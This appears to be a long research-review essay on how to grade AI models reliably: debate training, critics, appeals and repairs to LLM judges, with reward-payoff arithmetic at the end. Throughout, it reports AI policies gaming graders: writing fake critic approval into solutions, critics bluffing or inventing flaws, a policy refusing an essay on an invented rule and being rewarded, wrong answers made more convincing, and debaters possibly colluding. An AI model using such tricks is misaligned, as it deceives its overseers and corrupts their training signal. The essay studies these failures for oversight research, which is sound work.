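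The drawback of that promise, as with disclosed exploits, is that the model is still rewarded for cheating. But ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions could lose their value if developers use them to train bad behaviour away. A gentler option is to treat the confession as a bug report. In the Fibonacci task, the developers would leave the old reward in place and correct the test from 54 to 55, so that the next policy to return 54 fails.

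## The case for training a critic to argue before the grader

A confession covers only the faults the policy has noticed, and an appeal comes after the grader has already made its mistake. A critic tries to prevent the mistake by pointing out an answer's faults before the grader scores it.

A grader can be less capable than the policy it grades. Developers often grade a new model with an older or smaller one, and people already struggle to check some of what models produce. But a policy that can write an error too subtle for its grader to notice may also be able to find such errors and explain them in terms the grader can check. If so, grading should improve as the policy does.

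### Debate and self-critique

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two copies of a model against each other. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Because both debaters are trained to win, they focus on the point most likely to decide the matter, so the judge doesn't have to weigh everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali.

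The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, telling the truth is the best strategy for both debaters, and training should push them towards it. Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check finished answers can supervise problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. A judge who watches a perfectly played debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

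Counting the primes below a very large number is one such problem. One debater states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent says which. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The guarantee assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that follows a fixed, reliable procedure, so it shows what debate could do in principle and doesn't predict how it will work with people or language models.

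The only machine-learning experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed. Each revealed three pixels to a small classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The classifier recognised 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the pixels, the one arguing for the right digit won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though its opponent could choose the most convincing wrong digit.

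Irving and colleagues admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. They also worried that two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because neither told any, and then start lying again.

A simpler form of the idea uses critique without a contest. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people who worked alone. To check that the extra flaws were real, the researchers had writers plant a subtle flaw in some summaries. Raters found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the critiques and 27 percent without them. The critiques also lowered the average grade for model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 on a scale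 of 1 to 7.

On the summaries, the models were better at telling which of two answers was worse than at stating a flaw that a person would accept, so they seemed to detect more than they could explain. Larger models did not close this gap. Saunders and colleagues also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look like a sound critique of a bad one. Their critic learned only by imitation, which gave it little incentive to mislead, but rewarding a critic for changing the grader's judgment does create that incentive.

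Some later work did reward debaters for winning. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) used reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers, and debaters had to defend the wrong one half the time. The experiments showed that training could make debates more useful to a judge, but left open whether debate would improve the policy's own answers or stop it from exploiting the judge.

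### One policy in two roles

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. The model acts as both an author, which writes a solution, and a critic, which reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique. It can reason privately before writing in either role.

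The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stays frozen throughout training. It reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the author's final answer is correct. On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, and after that a weaker grader was supervising a stronger policy.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. The author's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give the author 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Apart from some penalties for bad formatting and excessive length, one role can gain only if the other loses, because the two rewards add up to one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) uses the same rewards in its theory. It shows that, where a suitable debate protocol exists,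 the side arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that gets a high reward whatever its opponent does. That result depends on a well-behaved judge, which a small language model may not be.

In a longer version, the author writes a rebuttal after the critique and the judge reads all three turns. To train one turn, the program keeps the earlier turns fixed and samples several versions of that turn, so differences in reward mostly reflect its quality. In the two-turn version, about half of the training goes to each role.

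The team compared debate with two alternatives. In the baseline, the author writes a solution and the same judge scores it without a critique. In the other, the policy trains with RLVR on the true answers, which gives an idea of how well it could do with a perfect grader. Debate and the baseline use the true answers only to measure results.

After training, developers keep only the author's first answer and discard the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post that shares the paper's title, compare the critic to a highly motivated attorney who argues against the solution whether or not it is correct. They would count the debate as working even if the critic lies, as long as the author's answers are accurate. When a model is rewarded for reporting faulty tests, by contrast, a false report is a failure.

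### The judge's correlation with the truth

To detect reward hacking, the team measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects.

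Suppose that 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts 63 of the correct answers and 9 of the wrong ones is right 84 percent of the time and has an MCC of 0.61. If the author then learns to sound so convincing that the judge accepts 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones, the judge's MCC drops to 0.20. Its accuracy drops only to 72 percent, because most of the answers are correct.

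In the baseline, the judge's MCC fell steadily, and the author's accuracy rose, peaked and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the author's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6 percent without debate, 74.7 percent with debate, and 77.3 percent with true answers as the reward. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect grader (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

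Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, and they are probably right. Developers would use an LLM judge mainly on tasks where they don't have the true answers, so they couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked. Comparing the peaks therefore favors the baseline, because developers wouldn't have the information needed to find its peak.

### What the author learned without a critic

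The author's most striking trick in the baseline was to add commentary to its solutions in the voice of the judge or a critic, although no critic took part. It did this in about 90 percent of solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. It also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

In one published example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in order, and the secretary types the top one whenever there is time. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8, and the problem is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The author assumed that letter 9 was always the first one typed after lunch, so the order depended only on which of the first seven letters remained, which gives 2⁷, or 128, possibilities. But the secretary may have typed letter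 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining letters. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704.

After giving its wrong answer, the author wrote a passage in which the critic checks every step and "can't find flaws", and called the problem an "easy win". The judge then repeated the faulty argument and accepted it. This was typical of late training, when the judge mostly retraced the author's steps and its written evaluations had shrunk from about 3,000 words to 500.

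The author did not develop the same hacks when it faced a critic, though it still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The team can't say exactly which hacks the critic prevented or how.

A side experiment suggests why such tricks spread so easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, a policy rewarded using the true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. The gap was smaller for a policy rewarded by the judge. The team thinks this is because a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every question, while a mathematical technique works only on some. A few hackable prompts could therefore do damage well beyond those prompts.

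### What the critic learned

Early in training, the critic often conceded that the solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The default prompt told it to be an "honest broker" that confirms correct solutions and mentions only errors that change the answer. Another prompt told it to make the strongest case against the author. The critic came to behave the same way under both because it was rewarded only for votes against the author.

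Some of its critiques were good. In one problem, the author needed the smallest possible value of a quantity, worked out that it couldn't be less than about 3.62, and assumed it could equal that value. The critic replied that at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions would have only one. The judge checked this at length and ruled against the author. More generally, the critic learned to point out steps the author had skipped and claims it hadn't justified, and these points persuaded the judge.

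The critic also learned to nitpick, complaining for example that a problem didn't specify whether its numbers were real or complex. Such complaints sometimes won a vote or two out of eight but rarely a majority. At other times the critic invented a flaw. It claimed that a correct solution to a logarithm problem contradicted itself, but the judge reworked the algebra and rejected the claim. The critic introduced both this invented flaw and the real one above as the "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt, so the judge could tell the two critiques apart only by doing the mathematics. Saunders and colleagues had warned about something very close to this.

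In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by bluffing because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The author's accuracy then collapsed. The team responded by telling the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing its reward in proportion to any excess. The limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to solutions or private reasoning. With 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, but accuracy did not collapse.

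Brown-Cohen and Kenton think the critic has a natural advantage because it sees the solution before it attacks and can adapt its arguments. They see a benefit in this, since the author has to write a solution that survives whatever the critic tries. But the critic mixed its real criticisms with capital letters and demands that the judge find a catastrophic flaw, which they recognise as an attempt to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a hacked judge by default unless developers restrict the players. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the critic did learn to exploit the judge.

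A 150-word limit keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it is a crude solution because a subtle error in a long proof can take more than 150 words to explain. The need for a limit also weakens the original argument that grading should improve as the policy becomes more capable. A more capable critic may find deeper flaws, but it may also write more persuasive false criticisms, even within the limit.

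### A weaker judge and dishonest prompts

Debate should matter most when the judge can't solve the problem itself. To test this, the team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. The author working alone hacked this weakened judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critique improved both the judge's MCC and the author's accuracy, and adding a rebuttal improved them further. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had with a critique alone. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, probably because the critique had already kept that judge's performance stable.

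The arguments themselves got worse. Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem. The author's rebuttals also turned to bold text, capital letters and accusations. In one example, though, the rebuttal worked as intended. The critic vaguely urged the judge to examine a piece of calculus, the author explained in a few sentences why the calculus was standard, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. It is encouraging that accuracy still improved, but nobody has explained why.

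The team also tried prompts that told the author to hide a subtle mistake and reach a wrong answer. At first it complied, sometimes even writing in its visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problem, and its peak accuracy was close to that of runs with ordinary prompts. In runs with the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge kept believing many of them, but the author's peak accuracy was about the same.

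This is weaker evidence for debate than it may seem. The author learned to ignore the prompt even when working alone, so the reward for correct answers, rather than the critic, overrode the instruction. A prompt is also easier to remove through training than a goal the policy has already learned, and Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild.

### Simpler methods that failed

Two simpler methods did worse than the baseline. The first had the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing. The policy hacked this judge faster, because the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness. The second made the author write its solution in short, numbered steps that would be easier to check. The author's accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because the format interfered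 with the mathematics.

Debate also failed to beat the baseline when the team allowed draws or used a ready-made critic that did not train along with the author.

The team also investigated why the critic stopped improving fairly early. They froze the author and used the true answers to reward the critic in two ways. In the first, the critic had to say whether the solution was correct, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the second, it had to bring the judge to the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could apparently recognise many wrong answers but struggled to persuade the judge that they were wrong. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting a flaw and explaining it.

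### How far the result reaches

Competition mathematics is one of the most favourable subjects for debate because a disputed step is either valid or not, and a weak judge can often check it by doing the algebra. The judge has no comparable check when the dispute is over whether a summary is fair or a reply is too flattering. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or sycophantic arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones on such tasks, and they hope to test debate on them next. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, as a substitute for true answers.

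The experiments also measured only whether the final answer was right, so a solution could reach the correct number through bad reasoning and still count as a success. A critic could therefore expose a real flaw without settling whether the final answer was correct, and the judge would then have to solve the problem itself. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work, as in the holiday example, where the judge has to settle only one point.

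The gain in peak accuracy is small and less certain than the statistics suggest. The team calculated a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There were only three baseline runs and four debate runs, which used different word limits or prompts. The comparison with true answers uses a single run, so the 45 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

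Debate also trained more slowly, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only half of the training went to the author's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking may come from this slower learning rather than from the critic. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they can't show how much of the delay it explains. The higher peak suggests that the critic did more than slow learning, although a lower learning rate can sometimes also raise the peak. A baseline run at the lower rate would help settle this.

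Nobody knows why accuracy with debate levelled off below the accuracy that true answers produced. The team matched authors and critics from different stages of training to see when learning stopped. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the author at about 40 percent. The two did not fall into the cycle of honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

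But debaters can settle into stable strategies without being honest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish before using debate as evidence that a model is safe. Training would have to get close to a point where neither debater could do better by changing its strategy and both were honest. The DeepMind critic settled on a strategy that included nitpicks and bluffs. That is acceptable if only the author's answers matter, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue, but this safety argument requires the critic to be honest too.

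### A critic with the same blind spots

Irving and colleagues recommended using the same weights for both debaters, because a debater much stronger than its opponent could tell lies that the opponent couldn't refute. Saunders and colleagues trained author and critic together because they expected the critic to know about any mistake that the author knew about. Shared weights should therefore help to catch deliberate deception. Irving and colleagues also suggested showing each debater the other's internal calculations, which would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. The DeepMind team kept each role's reasoning private.

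However, a critic that shares the policy's weights would probably miss honest mistakes. If the policy has wrongly learned that water always boils at 100 degrees, the critic will have the same false belief. It would still get more reward for objecting than for conceding, so it would probably object to something else in the answer and leave the real error unmentioned. Sharing weights can also cause the two roles to interfere with each other's learning, while separate weights would double the memory needed.

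*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss an error in their own output that they catch when the same error comes from outside. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that the average rate of such misses across fourteen open models was 64.5 percent, and that adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced it by 89.3 percent. These models had the knowledge to correct themselves but didn't use it. A critic in a debate sees the solution as another participant's work, so it should avoid much of this problem, though it can't make up for knowledge that neither the critic nor the solver has.

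A different model might have that knowledge. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of one model's work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had models look for them. Two reviews by fresh copies of the model that wrote the samples found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7 percent. But two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

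Even models from different companies increasingly make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. The DeepMind team's failure with ready-made critics suggests that an outside critic would also need its own training.

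Some errors would escape both debaters, however different they were. Buhl and colleagues discuss *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither side could find with any realistic amount of computing. In ordinary debate, a dishonest author can use such an argument to avoid losing, because the critic can't identify the flaw. Buhl and colleagues describe a newer protocol in which the critic instead assigns a probability to each step of the argument. They believe this would make obfuscation a losing strategy, at least for questions where small changes in those probabilities don't change the answer.

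All of this assumes that both debaters are trying to win. When one policy plays both roles, the constant-sum reward discourages collusion, because a critic that keeps quiet about a flaw loses reward. But a policy that already had its own goals might accept that loss and never use its best counterarguments, so training would never reinforce them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training early, before a model is misaligned enough to collude. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that a policy isn't passing up reward this way, but say nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably.

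## The case for repairing the grader instead

An adjudicator has to rule on each critic's objection, appeal or report of a faulty test. Sceptics think this defeats the purpose, because the adjudicator is itself a grader. It reads text written by a policy and gives a verdict that affects the policy's reward. A policy that can learn to fool the grader can also learn to fool the adjudicator, and a second adjudicator above the first has the same weakness. If developers do have an adjudicator that is hard to fool, they could use it to grade the answers in the first place. On this view, they should put their effort into the grader.

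The last step of the argument ignores cost. Developers may be able to afford a careful adjudicator, especially a human one, for one answer in a thousand, and they can use objections to choose which one. The sceptics have a better case if reading objections makes adjudicators less accurate.

### Judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, tested nine leading models as judges on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Trivial variations, such as repeating the question or reordering the arguments, changed 2 to 9 percent of verdicts. When another model argued against the verdict for up to ten rounds and adapted to the judge's replies, 62 to 91 percent of verdicts changed, depending on the task. Where the researchers knew the right answer, the verdicts mostly changed for the worse.

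These figures probably overstate the danger for appeals. The researchers picked items that judges were likely to find uncertain, and the persuader always opposed the first verdict, even when that verdict was right. A policy that loses reward for bad appeals would be more selective. The judges kept about 80 percent of their verdicts after the persuader's first message and fewer after each further round, so limiting a policy to one objection would help. But the most effective opening was a made-up claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, and a policy could easily learn to write that.

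The way an objection is presented can also affect the judge's decision. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions and then showed them a conflicting answer from another model. The models accepted the conflicting answer more often when it came as a user's reply to their own answer than when they compared the two side by side. They were also more likely to accept it when it came with detailed reasoning, even if the conclusion was wrong. Developers should therefore probably give the answer and the objection together to a fresh adjudicator, rather than ask the original grader to reconsider. Detailed but wrong reasoning could still mislead the adjudicator, and rewarding a policy for winning appeals would encourage it to produce such reasoning.

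### More convincing wrong answers

A model can fool a grader without contesting its grades, and the usual repairs to the grader may not help. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model on school maths problems by self-play. The model wrote several answers to each problem and judged its own answers without an answer key, and training favoured the answers it accepted over those it rejected. Zhou had the model answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. He measured accuracy with a key the model never saw.

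After two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge passed had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. The model had learned to make its mistakes more convincing. The wrong answers that passed were tidy and slightly shorter than before, so length and formatting did not explain why the judge passed them. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, the pass rate did not inflate.

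The gap between the pass rate and accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. In this experiment it reached 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the model reasoned before answering and got 84 percent of problems right, the gap was only 0.09. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the policy usually fails. Developers can't simply avoid those tasks, because a policy has little to learn from problems it already solves.

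An obvious repair is to add judges. Zhou used three models from different developers (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) and accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in one training run, and 65 percent on average over three runs. In the run with the 55 percent rate, the judges individually accepted 91, 57 and 92 percent of the wrong answers, so the panel was barely stricter than its strictest member. If the judges' mistakes had been unrelated, all three would have accepted only about 48 percent (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92).

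Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, and an answer that looks plausible to one tends to look plausible to the others. If that is right, changing the voting rule won't help, because any rule under which an extra vote to accept can't cause a rejection will let through answers that convince all the judges. When the panel's verdict was used as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent.

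### Making the judge answer first

One change that did work was requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept only an exact match. When Zhou had only told the judge to solve each problem independently before scoring the answer, it still accepted 71.9 percent of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. The new requirement reduced false acceptances to 1.2 percent. The judge could see the policy's answer both times, and its own answers were right 97 percent of the time, so it had already been capable of catching these errors.

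Seeing an answer biases a judge because following someone else's steps is easier than working out its own. The judge checks whether each step looks reasonable, and its supposedly independent solution drifts towards the answer it was shown. The DeepMind judge did much the same when it repeated the faulty argument about the secretary's letters. Having the judge commit to its own answer before it sees the other one prevents this drift.

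An independent judge that accepts only exact matches will pass a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so it can't be fooled more often than it makes mistakes. Zhou's judge got about 7 percent of problems wrong when working alone, so it should have accepted at most about 7 percent of the wrong answers. It accepted 71.9 percent, which shows that it wasn't working independently, even though it had been told to.

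The limit is less reassuring when the judge and the policy share a false belief, because the judge needs to be accurate on the questions the policy gets wrong.

Some of the improvement may also come from letting the judge write more. Zhou's ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason first. It would be useful to test the ordinary judge with the same limit.

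Zhou also trained the policy with this kind of judge, which solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers. This repair stopped the policy from learning to deceive the judge, but the policy's accuracy at maths hardly changed.

Zhou tested answers rather than objections, but a persuasive objection could bias an adjudicator in the same way, because it also supplies a conclusion and the steps leading to it. When a policy claims that a test should expect 55 instead of 54, the adjudicator should work out the tenth Fibonacci number before reading the argument. The right-of-appeal proposal has a similar safeguard, since one adjudicator judges the task before and after reading the appeal.

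If the adjudicator's first answer is final, the content of the objection doesn't matter, and objecting only requests a second look. If the adjudicator can revise its answer after reading the objection, a persuasive but false objection can still make that answer worse.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Answer-first judging doesn't work for open-ended tasks such as essays, because there is no answer to match. Developers can instead have the judge reason at length before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether this prevents reward hacking. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the source of correct scores and trained smaller judges to imitate it, some on its scores alone and others on its reasoning as well. They then trained policies against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score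 the policies' outputs.

Every policy trained against a judge that didn't reason ended up hacking it. The policy's scores from that judge rose towards the maximum while its scores from the large model fell. Bigger judges of this kind only delayed the hacking. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept improving by the large model's standards too, but the team read their outputs and found that the higher scores were misleading.

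One policy, asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, refused, claiming that platform rules forbade writing text. It then marked the end of its response, praised the refusal as correct, and made up a rule that banned the request. The large model accepted the invented rule as real and considered giving the answer 9 out of 9. The team checked more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The strategy also worked on a public creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

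Liu and colleagues rewrote the large model's instructions several times to target the trick, without success. The reasoning judges had learned to reason like the large model and may also have picked up its weaknesses, which would explain why a policy trained to score well with the small judge could exploit both. The regress argument applies to repairs too, since even with a better judge and a still better one to check it, the team needed people to read the answers to find the problem.

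### Training the grader on its own mistakes

Another repair is to search for a grader's mistakes and train it not to repeat them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Adv-RM in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They train a separate model to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. Such an answer is probably bad, so they pair it with an ordinary answer, label the ordinary one as better, and add the pair to the first reward model's training data. After adding about 1,000 of these pairs, they retrain the reward model from scratch and search for its mistakes again.

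The attacks worked on three leading reward models, and human raters agreed in 79 to 100 percent of cases that the highly scored answer was the worse one. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. After two rounds of repair, the attacks stopped working on the reward models the team had retrained. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training.

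The whole process takes about three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF, and it can't detect a bad answer that both reward models score highly. Zhou's results suggest that training may produce many such answers.

A grader can also become unreliable because the policy changes. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) pause training at intervals, have an expert write detailed feedback on the policy's latest answers, and train the reward model on that feedback. The expert in their experiments was a stronger model standing in for a person. When they trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments, this method matched the improvement from having the expert score every answer, with a tenth as many expert reviews. Rewriting the reward model's instructions instead recovered only about 35 percent of that improvement.

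The expert's reasons were important. In a second experiment, on short stories, a reward model that learned only the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of each update, while one that also learned the written feedback lasted much longer. This approach depends on an expert who can judge the work, and Ye and Benton deliberately leave aside tasks that are too hard for people to supervise.

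### Discarding scores that judges disagree on

When two judges disagree about an answer, developers can leave it out of training instead of averaging the scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with two judges scoring each answer from 1 to 5. They gave more weight to the more confident judge and ignored answers on which the scores differed by more than 1.2 points. The model scored 0.364 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.339 for the best model trained with a single judge. Without the filter, a model trained with the same two judges scored 0.330, lower than with either judge alone.

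The result may be fragile. With another pair of judges, the team tried four cut-offs for disagreement, and only one did better than no filter. They chose that cut-off using questions from the benchmark on which they later reported results, which may have inflated the gain. On a set of hard science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

A disagreement filter also can't catch the errors that got past Zhou's panel, because all three judges agreed on those. And when one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses, the filter discards the answer, so the policy doesn't learn from the warning. Sending such cases to a person would make better use of the disagreement, provided there are few enough to review.

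### What the policy can add

All these repairs need a way to find where the grader fails. Zhou had an answer key, and the team that found the invented policies read the outputs. Developers often have no answer key and can't read every output. A model that uses an exploit thousands of times may be able to describe it, which is the idea behind *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*.

But developers can learn a lot about a grader's flaws from a policy's answers, without asking the policy to critique the grader. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) studied judges that score answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge gave it credit anyway. To see how common this was, the researchers deleted the required content from 1,000 answers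 that had earned credit. One judge still gave credit 82 percent of the time, and a newer one did so 70 percent of the time.

The repaired grader gives credit only if an answer contains the required content and supports it, and the method uses the policy's latest answers to find and reword vague requirements. Accuracy on a set of medical research questions was 6 to 20 percentage points higher than with training on a fixed rubric. The method also changed the training questions and added a second reward, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from rewording the rubric. Still, the policy's answers helped the researchers find faults in the rubric, even though the policy never objected to it.

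Knowing where a grader fails may also be less useful than it sounds. Ye and Benton requested expert feedback on the answers where the reward model was least certain, or where it disagreed most with the expert. Neither method worked better than choosing answers at random. They tested this only when rewriting the reward model's instructions, which was their weaker method. An explanation from the policy might contain more than a list of difficult cases, but supporters of objections would need to show that it does.

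Repairing the grader gets harder once the policy can do things the grader can't. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each coding problem, then measured the gap between how often they approved their picks and how often those picks worked. Having an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution before judging narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

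When problems have exact answers, a weak judge also rejects correct ones. Suppose a judge solves 30 percent of the problems and accepts only answers that match its own. If it does no better on the problems the policy solves, it would reject about 70 percent of the policy's correct answers. Training would then reward the policy for matching the judge's answers rather than for being correct.

A judge in that position needs help from something more capable, such as a critic in a debate, but that help may be misleading. The safest help is evidence the judge can check without solving the task, such as the pair of bad programs in the Fibonacci example.

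## What reward separates a sound objection from a false one

Training makes a policy object more often when objecting has earned more reward than its other options. Developers can set the bonus for a sound objection and the penalty for a rejected one, but whether they encourage honesty depends on how well the adjudicator tells sound objections from false ones.

### When an objection pays

Suppose the policy has to choose between attempting a task and objecting that the task is broken. The adjudicator upholds the objection with probability u. If that happens, the policy earns a bonus b, and otherwise it loses a penalty c. Attempting the task would earn s on average. The expected reward from objecting is u × b − (1 − u) × c, which is greater than s exactly when

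u > (s + c) / (b + c)

Suppose an upheld objection earns a reward b of 1, the same as a pass, and a rejected one incurs a penalty c of 0.25. On a hard task that the policy passes 5 percent of the time, s is 0.05, and false objections earn more than attempting the task if the adjudicator upholds more than 24 percent of them. If it upholds 25 percent, they earn 0.0625 on average, compared with 0.05 for an attempt. On an easy task, where s is 0.9, the threshold is 92 percent, so the same adjudicator gives the policy no incentive to object falsely.

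Raising the penalty c to 1 moves the hard-task threshold to 0.525, so a policy no longer gains by making false objections. But if the adjudicator upholds only half of all sound objections, a policy that is certain it is right also does better by staying silent. With this adjudicator, the penalty on hard tasks has to be between about 0.27 and 0.9, because a lower one makes false objections worthwhile and a higher one deters sound ones. If the adjudicator upheld 90 percent of sound objections and 5 percent of false ones, any penalty between 0 and 8.5 would work. If it upheld both kinds equally often, no penalty would work.

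An objection is rarely certain to be sound, so the size of the penalty matters even with the better adjudicator. At a penalty of 0.25, objecting on the hard task raises the policy's expected reward once the objection has a 22 percent chance of being right. At a penalty of 1, that chance must reach 56 percent.

If the policy can object and still attempt the task, s drops out of the condition. The result is the same as a quiz scoring rule discussed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A correct answer earns 1, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. Developers would need a penalty of 3 to discourage objections with less than a 75 percent chance of success, and a penalty of 9 to discourage those with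 less than a 90 percent chance.

The condition also explains why exploitable tests are a special problem. If a policy has learned a trick that always passes, its s is 1, and an objection with a bonus of 1 cannot earn more than that. *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* sets the bonus at 110 percent of a pass for this reason. With a penalty of 0.25, though, a report would still need a 93 percent chance of success to earn more reward than the trick.

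That proposal does not penalise an occasional rejected report, so a policy facing a secure test can submit a false report and lose nothing if the judges reject it. Dearnaley calls this "gambling on judge mistakes" and would penalise it only if the policy does it habitually, so the design depends on detecting a pattern across many reports.

### What a stated probability measures

The right-of-appeal proposal asks the policy to state a probability that its appeal will succeed and penalises it with a Brier score. If the policy states q and the true chance is u, the average penalty is

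u(1 − q)² + (1 − u)q² = (q − u)² + u(1 − u)

The policy's statement affects only the first term, which is zero when q equals u. Stating the true chance is therefore the best strategy.

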